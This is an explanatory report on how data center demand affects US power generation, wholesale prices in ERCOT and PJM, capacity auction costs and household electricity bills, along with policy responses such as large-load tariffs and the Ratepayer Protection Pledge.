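| PJM load growth, average per year | 3.2% | 4.7% |
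| US gas generation, 2025 to 2027 | +29 billion kWh (1.7%) | +123 billion kWh (7.3%) |
| ERCOT gas generation, 2025 to 2027 | +68 billion kWh | +105 billion kWh |
| US coal generation, 2025 to 2027 | −68 billion kWh (−9.3%) | −37 billion kWh (−5.0%) |
| ERCOT wholesale price in 2027 | $47 per MWh | about $85 per MWh |
| Average of other main hubs in 2027 | $48 per MWh | about $50 per MWh |

The February forecast shows gas generation rising in ERCOT by enough to imply that it falls in the rest of the country. If demand grew faster, gas generation would rise in both.

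Gas plants would generate 94 billion kWh more in 2027 than in the February forecast, and coal plants 31 billion kWh more, the same three-to-one split used in the data center example. In PJM, MISO and the Southeast, coal would supply more than half of the extra generation because coal plants there have spare capacity. At the rough emission rates above, the extra gas and coal generation would release about 62 million tons of CO₂ in 2027, nearly as much as the EIA now expects national emissions to fall in 2026.

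The effect on prices would be small in most places. The 2027 price would be $2.60 per MWh higher in PJM, $3.00 higher in New England and New York, and $1.30 higher in California and the Southwest. Higher gas prices alone could account for the average increase of $2.10 outside ERCOT. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 MMBtu to produce a megawatt-hour, so an extra $0.50 per MMBtu would raise its costs by about $3.50 per MWh.

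In ERCOT, the price would rise by $37 per MWh, or 79%. More expensive gas can explain only about a tenth of that.

### Why ERCOT's prices are so sensitive

A grid operator generally calls on the cheapest available plants first. In most US wholesale markets, including ERCOT's, the most expensive plant needed at a given time sets the price for all of them. An extra gigawatt of demand barely changes the price when there is plenty of spare capacity, because the next plant costs about as much to run as the last. But if nearly every plant is already running, the next one may be old and inefficient, and the price can jump.

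Most grids can import power from their neighbors. PJM can import it from the rest of the eastern United States, so extra demand there is spread over many more plants. ERCOT has only limited connections to other grids and must meet almost all of its demand with its own plants. In the EIA's model, problems occur mainly in late summer, when Texans use the most air conditioning and wind generation is usually near its lowest.

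The average increase of $37 could therefore come from a few evenings when supply is very tight. If prices were about $3,200 higher in 100 hours of the year and unchanged in the other 8,660, the simple average would rise by $37.

This also means the result depends heavily on how fast demand grows. In the scenario, ERCOT's 2027 load would be about 9% higher than in the February forecast. But the EIA has since lowered its forecast for Texas, and its August growth rates put the 2027 load about 10% below the February forecast and 18% below the scenario. The large price increase is therefore much less likely in 2027 than it seemed in March, although the August figures came before the end of a very hot summer.

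Gas has also become cheaper than the EIA expected. In February the agency forecast that gas at Henry Hub, the main US pricing point, would cost about $4.40 per MMBtu in 2027. By October it had lowered that forecast to $3.16. Even with the scenario's extra $0.50, gas would now cost less than in the original forecast.

### Record demand and low prices in summer 2026

Texas had a partial test of these ideas in the summer of 2026. ERCOT's demand peaked at 91.1 GW on 22 July, 6% above the previous record, but prices stayed low. Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *By the Numbers*, compare that summer with 2023, the last time that Texas set an annual peak record. They work for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which advocates a shift to renewable energy, but most of their comparison consists of market data:

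| ERCOT, June to September | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a day-ahead price above $125 per MWh | 75 | 5 |
| Highest day-ahead price per MWh | $4,213 | $229 |
| Solar capacity | 22.2 GW | 41.2 GW |
| Battery capacity | 5.1 GW | 21.6 GW |
| Solar share of demand at the daily peak in August | 13.6% | almost 33% |

Day-ahead prices are set in an auction held the day before delivery. Prices for immediate delivery were also low, peaking at $378 per MWh for five minutes on 22 July, compared with $4,477 in the hour of record demand in 2023.

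The timing of the supply supports the view that solar panels and batteries were decisive. When demand peaked at 6 p.m. on 22 July, gas supplied 48% of the power and solar 32%, according to *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* (Mey, 2026). As the sun went down, batteries took over part of the load, and by 8 p.m. they were delivering 11.4 GW, more than coal or nuclear plants. Analysts quoted in S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026) also partly credited solar for the low prices.

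Cheap gas also helped lower wholesale prices. Before the summer, the EIA (2026) forecast that they would be lower than in summer 2025, mainly because of cheap gas. But gas was also cheap in the summer of 2023, so it can't explain why prices were so much lower in 2026 than in 2023.

FactSet's *ERCOT Prices Remain Steady Despite Record Load* (2026) found that average day-ahead prices in ERCOT were only 15% higher during the weeks of record demand than in the rest of the summer. In PJM they were 90% higher during a similar period, and went above $1,000 per MWh on two days. ERCOT had added 60 GW of capacity since the start of 2022, while PJM, whose peak demand is almost twice as high, had added 22 GW.

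Prices were calm on ERCOT's isolated grid and volatile on PJM's connected one, the opposite of what the March scenario might suggest. In November 2025 the EIA had similarly expected prices at ERCOT's main hub to rise by 45% in 2026 because of summer spikes, Facilities Dive reported, and the average US wholesale price to reach $51 per MWh. In October 2026 the agency put the national average at $52, but the largest increase was in PJM, at 41%. It attributed the higher national price mainly to extreme weather, including the January storm, and described prices at most other hubs as relatively stable.

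The EIA may therefore overestimate how easily prices spike in Texas. The summer doesn't disprove the March scenario, though, because in that scenario demand grows much faster while the supply of power plants stays as planned. In Texas, new supply kept up with demand. ERCOT's demand grew by 5.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Wamsted and Feaster, which is about a third of the rate in the scenario. The EIA also expected most of the price increase to come in 2027.

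Solar panels and batteries are also better suited to air conditioning than to data centers. Demand for cooling peaks in the afternoon and early evening, when the sun is up or the batteries are still charged, while data centers draw power all night. On the record days in July, prices faced upward pressure only once the batteries began to run down, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*. If data centers added several gigawatts of demand late in the evening, batteries would run down sooner or gas plants would have to generate more.

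Few of the planned data centers were running yet, so this was largely untested. The largest new customer on the Texas grid in 2026 was OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene. FactSet estimates that peak demand there rose by about 400 megawatts, a third of what the site is due to use. In August, Texas was still holding back 17 other large data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined demand more than 16 times that.

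## Do data centers raise other customers' electricity bills?

Data centers have raised bills in the PJM region, mainly by increasing what customers pay to keep enough power plants available. The evidence that they have raised bills elsewhere is weaker. Across the states, growing demand tended to lower average electricity prices slightly between 2019 and 2024, but the effect on household prices was smaller and less certain. The effect of data centers on bills depends largely on whether a region has spare capacity in its power plants and power lines, and on how its regulators divide the costs.

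### The price forecasts

In November the EIA expected the average residential price to rise from 17.2 cents per kWh in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027, increases of nearly 6% and 3%. A household that used the 2025 average of 10,479 kWh every year would pay about $1,800 in 2025, $1,910 in 2026 and $1,960 in 2027.

The largest increases are on the East Coast, where in May the EIA expected prices to rise by as much as 7% a year. Utilities there, quoted in Facilities Dive, attribute the increases to more expensive fuel and to spending to help the transmission grid withstand extreme weather and meet rising demand. The EIA does not estimate how much each cause contributes.

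Wholesale prices are rising too, but unevenly. In October, the EIA forecast an average of $52 per MWh for 2026, 11% above the 2025 average, and attributed this mainly to extreme weather. It expected prices to rise by 41% in PJM but fall by 23% at the main trading hub in the Northwest. An 11% rise is about $5 per MWh, or 0.5 cents per kWh. Even if utilities passed it all on immediately, it would explain only half of the increase in the residential price. Many utilities own power plants or buy electricity on long contracts, so a change in wholesale prices may not affect their customers' bills for a year or more.

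### What a bill pays for

A new data center can affect each part of a bill differently:

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | How a data center can raise it | How a data center can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and other costs of generating electricity | More expensive plants have to run | Its owner pays for new low-cost plants |
| Capacity | Keeping enough plants available for peak demand | The grid needs more plants | It brings its own plants or uses less at peak times |
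| Wires | Transmission lines and local distribution | It needs new lines and substations | It shares the cost of existing ones |
| Other charges | Storm repairs, public programs and similar costs | It seldom does | It shares these costs too |

Nationally, Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists natural gas prices and spending on wires among the main causes of electricity price changes. Utilities spent much more on local distribution between 2021 and 2025. Rhodium expects wires spending to stay high through 2030 because utilities have to serve new demand, prepare for bad weather and replace old equipment.

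Charges unrelated to data centers can also raise bills a great deal. In Maine, for example, the largest utility raised its storm recovery charge from about 0.1 cents per kWh in late 2020 to 1.8 cents in late 2024 (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*). That increase of 1.7 cents is as large as the rise the EIA expects in the average US residential price from 2024 to 2026.

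Capacity has become a much larger part of the cost of wholesale power in PJM. Wholesale power cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Capacity rose from $6.39 to $19.61 per MWh, about a third of the total increase. From June to December 2025, customers paid more for capacity than for transmission for the first time since 2019, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, which checks whether the region's power markets are competitive.

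### How the same data center could raise or lower prices

Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kWh a year at an average price of 14 cents per kWh. It spends $1.6 billion on wires and other fixed costs and $1.2 billion, or 6 cents per kWh, on energy and capacity. A data center then adds 2 billion kWh, or 10%, to its sales.

If the region has spare capacity, the utility might spend $40 million a year on new wires and still pay 6 cents for energy and capacity. If power plants and wires are in short supply, it might spend $200 million a year on new wires, and the extra demand might raise the price of energy and capacity to 7 cents for all customers.

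| | Before | With spare capacity | In a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, billion kWh | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Wires and other fixed costs | $1.60 billion | $1.64 billion | $1.80 billion |
| Energy and capacity | $1.20 billion | $1.32 billion | $1.54 billion |
| Total cost | $2.80 billion | $2.96 billion | $3.34 billion |
| **Average price per kWh** | **14.0 cents** | **13.5 cents** | **15.2 cents** |

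The average price falls if the extra cost per extra kWh is less than the old average price. With spare capacity, the data center adds $160 million in costs, or 8 cents for each kWh it uses. In the shortage, it adds $540 million, or 27 cents.

Other customers' prices also depend on the data center's rate. Suppose it negotiated 7 cents when the region had spare capacity. It would pay $140 million toward the $160 million of extra costs, and everyone else's price would rise to 14.1 cents even though the overall average price fell.

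Charging the data center for its own wires would not fully protect other customers in a shortage. If the data center paid for all of its new wires plus 7 cents for energy and capacity, its rate would be 17 cents. Other customers would still pay 15 cents instead of 14, because their energy and capacity would cost more.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM buys most of its capacity at auction. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes the auction of July 2026, which covered the year from June 2028 to May 2029. In outline, it worked like this:

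1. PJM forecast the highest demand in that year, including the data centers that utilities expected to connect.
2. It added a reserve, so that it would expect to run short on only one day in ten years. For 2028/2029 the reserve was 20%.
3. It discounted each plant's capacity for the risk that the plant would not be available when needed. Measured in these discounted megawatts, the target was 156,013 MW.
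4. Plant owners offered their capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM limited the offers from existing plants to stop owners from exploiting a shortage.
5. PJM accepted the cheapest offers first, until they met a demand curve that sets how much it will pay for each amount of capacity. The curve allows a higher price when supply is short.
6. Every accepted plant received the same price. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay the cost and recover it from their customers.

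Because every plant receives the same price, a small increase in demand can be expensive. Raising the price by $10 per megawatt-day across the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July would cost about $505 million a year.

The auction is meant to encourage companies to build plants when supply is short. PJM normally holds it more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the July auction only about 23 months before. That is too little time to build a large gas plant, so a high price mostly raised payments to existing plants. New plants and upgrades added 525 MW, while forecast demand rose by 1,375 MW. PJM aims to return to the normal schedule in May 2027, according to its annual report.

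### Record prices and a shortfall

The price rose ninefold between the auctions for 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 and has stayed high since:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Target reserve | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
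| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

For 2028/2029, PJM bought 138,318 MW at auction. Utilities that arrange their own capacity supplied another 10,864 MW, which left the region 6,831 MW short of its target. PJM had been about 6,500 MW short in the previous auction, and its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that earlier shortfall to the surge in data centers and to supply chain problems that slowed new plants. With smaller reserves, PJM would face a greater risk of blackouts during a heat wave or if several plants failed at once, though blackouts are not certain.

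The last three auctions ended at a price cap, which resulted from an agreement between PJM and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. PJM estimates that without the cap, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, and the price would have been $555 per megawatt-day in most of the region. Yet PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more. Even if it had accepted every offer, it would have been about 5,600 MW short.

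In the short run, the cap saved customers $13.3 billion with almost no loss of supply. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment in new plants, and its simulation can't test this because it uses the offers that owners made with the cap in place.

### How much of the cost is due to data centers?

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by comparing the auction's cost with and without their demand. It attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost to data centers, Utility Dive reports. For the last four auctions combined, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost, or 46%, to them.

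According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the 2027/2028 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion for sites that companies had not yet built. Customers will pay that money whether or not the data centers open on time.

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Industrial Info Resources that this was "a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint". But data centers that are running will pay part of the $29.4 billion through their own bills. The totals also overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

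Cost per kWh is a better guide to household bills. According to the monitor's report on the first half of 2026, cited by Utility Dive, data centers added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale price through the capacity market alone, which was 9% of the total price. If suppliers passed this on evenly, a household using 10,479 kWh a year would pay about $110 more. Actual effects will vary with each supplier's contracts and each state's rules. PJM (2026) also notes that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a retail bill.

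PJM carries about a fifth of the country's electricity, so an extra $10.48 per MWh there would raise the US average price by about 0.2 cents per kWh. The EIA expects the residential price to rise by 1.7 cents from 2024 to 2026, so capacity costs caused by data centers in PJM might explain about an eighth of the national increase. Data centers' total effect on prices could be larger, because the monitor's figure leaves out their effect on energy and transmission costs.

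### Is PJM's market design to blame?

Some analysts blame PJM more than data centers. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that the main causes of higher bills are the auction's design and the way PJM models supply and demand. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on power plants and data centers and gives its clients access to the reconstructed model.

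PJM's modeling choices affect both the supply it counts and the amount it has to buy. For 2024/2025, PJM discounted the generation on offer to 96% of its installed capacity. It then changed its method, and the next year it discounted the generation on offer to 79%. PJM measures its target in the same discounted megawatts, so the change lowered both supply and the target. But an error in either one could make the market look tighter than it is. For 2028/2029, PJM raised the target by 3,613 MW, and higher forecast demand accounts for only about 1,300 MW of that. The rest came from a higher factor for converting peak demand into a capacity target, although PJM also credited plants with more of their capacity in the same auction.

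According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, PJM itself also wrote in May 2026 that the market's current design cannot secure enough supply, partly because it guarantees a price for only one year. A company that builds a gas plant needs income for decades.

These criticisms and the monitor's finding about data centers could both be right. The monitor's calculation removes data centers and keeps PJM's rules, while Boswall and colleagues correct what they see as errors in PJM's model. A badly designed auction makes new demand more expensive, so the $12 billion and the $29.4 billion overlap and should not be added together.

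### Evidence from the states

Wiser and colleagues, who work at Berkeley Lab, found that electricity prices tended to fall where demand grew. They compared price changes in the 48 contiguous states, mainly from 2019 to 2024. Their regression has this form:

Δp = α + βX + γΔp₀ + e

Here Δp is the change in a state's average retail price after inflation, and Δp₀ is the change over the previous five years. X stands for seven other variables: growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, large wind and solar farms, state renewable energy requirements, reliance on natural gas, major power outages, and a separate term for California, where wildfires have raised costs. As in the EIA's sales equations, e is the part of the change that the other terms don't explain.

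From 2019 to 2024, a 10% increase in electricity sales was associated with a price reduction of 0.6 cents per kWh (standard error 0.1 cents). In the worked example above, the same growth lowers the average price by about 0.5 cents per kWh when there is spare capacity. Wiser and colleagues similarly explain that much of utilities' recent spending has gone to replacing or repairing old wires, and that growth in sales spreads that cost over more kWh.

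Prices fell with growing sales in all five periods the researchers tested, though the effect was statistically significant in only three. For 2019 to 2024, the model's estimate was within 0.5 cents of the actual price change in 38 states.

According to the study, the average US electricity price rose by 23% from 2019 to 2024, about the same as inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell in 31 states.

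The effect on residential prices alone was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Commercial customers led the growth in demand, and utilities tended to divide costs in ways that favored large customers. Wiser and colleagues also cite a warning by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School that households may be paying for power supplied to technology companies.

Other explanations are possible. The regression covers only 48 states, too few to separate many causes, and some of the causes it includes tend to occur together. High prices might also have reduced electricity use, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers think this effect is small because people change their electricity use little in response to price, at least over five years.

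### Why the past may be a poor guide

The study ends in 2024, when PJM still had spare capacity. In its auctions for 2019/2020 through 2024/2025, PJM obtained reserves of 20% to 23% and needed 15% to 18%. For 2028/2029, it obtained 14.7% but needed 20%. With capacity now scarce, a data center would compete with other customers for it instead of helping to pay for idle plants, as it did in 2020.

Comparing states also misses costs that cross state lines. A new data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, because the same auction covers both states. If demand in New Jersey stayed flat, the regression would treat this as a price increase without demand growth, and would therefore underestimate the cost of growth.

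Wiser and colleagues recognize that supply shortages could change the result, and point to PJM's recent auctions, where demand growth raised retail prices. They cite a report that New Jersey households' electricity bills rose 20% in 2025. They do not know how long such increases will last, because that depends on how cheaply companies can build new power plants and power lines.

Shortages can also raise energy prices, as in the EIA's faster-growth scenario for Texas. The study is therefore good evidence that growth does not always raise prices, but it is a poor guide to bills in PJM today.

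### Separate rates for large customers

Regulators can put data centers in a rate class of their own. A typical large-load tariff requires the customer to sign a long contract, provide financial security and pay for most of the power it reserved even if it uses less. In the worked example, a tariff like this would keep households from having to pay $200 million a year in wires costs if the data center closed early. PJM staff have suggested that large customers also provide financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, Utility Dive reports.

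The main objection is that a utility's tariff covers only that utility's costs, so it can't stop a data center from raising the price of energy or capacity across a regional market. The rate also has to reflect what it costs to serve the data center, which is hard to separate out when a new line serves several customers.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power supplies for their data centers and to pay for all the wires and equipment needed to deliver the power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). MeriTalk reports that they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and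 infrastructure even if they don't use the electricity.

*President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (White House, 2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, as saying the companies had promised that new data centers would not raise residential prices.

The pledge goes further than most tariffs because it covers new power plants as well as wires, but no regulator can enforce it. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory, and the law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes it as self-commitment by the industry, not a new legal requirement. The Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) says the announcement gave few details. The pledge does not cover developers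 that did not sign it, and a signatory could keep its promise and still raise prices for several years if its data center opened before its new power plant.

### Making data centers bring their own power

Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to require new data centers to bring their own generation or have PJM buy capacity for them separately under 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. Either way, their demand would no longer raise the price in the main auction. In the worked example, this would keep the price everyone else pays for energy and capacity closer to 6 cents.

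The main objection is that, given the long wait for gas turbines, a strict rule could delay data centers that the grid could serve for most of the year. The shortage would also remain if a data center could meet the rule by signing a contract with an existing plant, because that plant would no longer be available to other customers.

Another option is to connect data centers but cut their supply when power is scarce. PJM proposed a version of this in 2025, called non-capacity-backed load, but dropped it after wide opposition. In July 2026, PJM's board again proposed rules for cutting data centers' supply, along with a "backstop" auction to buy more capacity, as reported in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026). Data centers that cannot tolerate interruptions would need batteries or generators.

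Long contracts carry a different risk, because someone has to pay for the new plants even if the data centers PJM bought them for never open. PJM first planned to buy 6,800 MW in the backstop auction, but utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If the lower forecasts also apply to 2028/2029, part of the 6,831 MW shortfall may never appear, although customers will still pay the price set in July.

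That is one reason the next regular auction is in dispute. PJM plans to hold it in December, but state consumer advocates and the market monitor want a delay until PJM removes data centers from the forecast. They argue that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). A delay would leave companies less time to build plants before the delivery year. And if PJM left data centers out of the forecast but connected them anyway, it would have too little capacity unless it could cut their power in a shortage.
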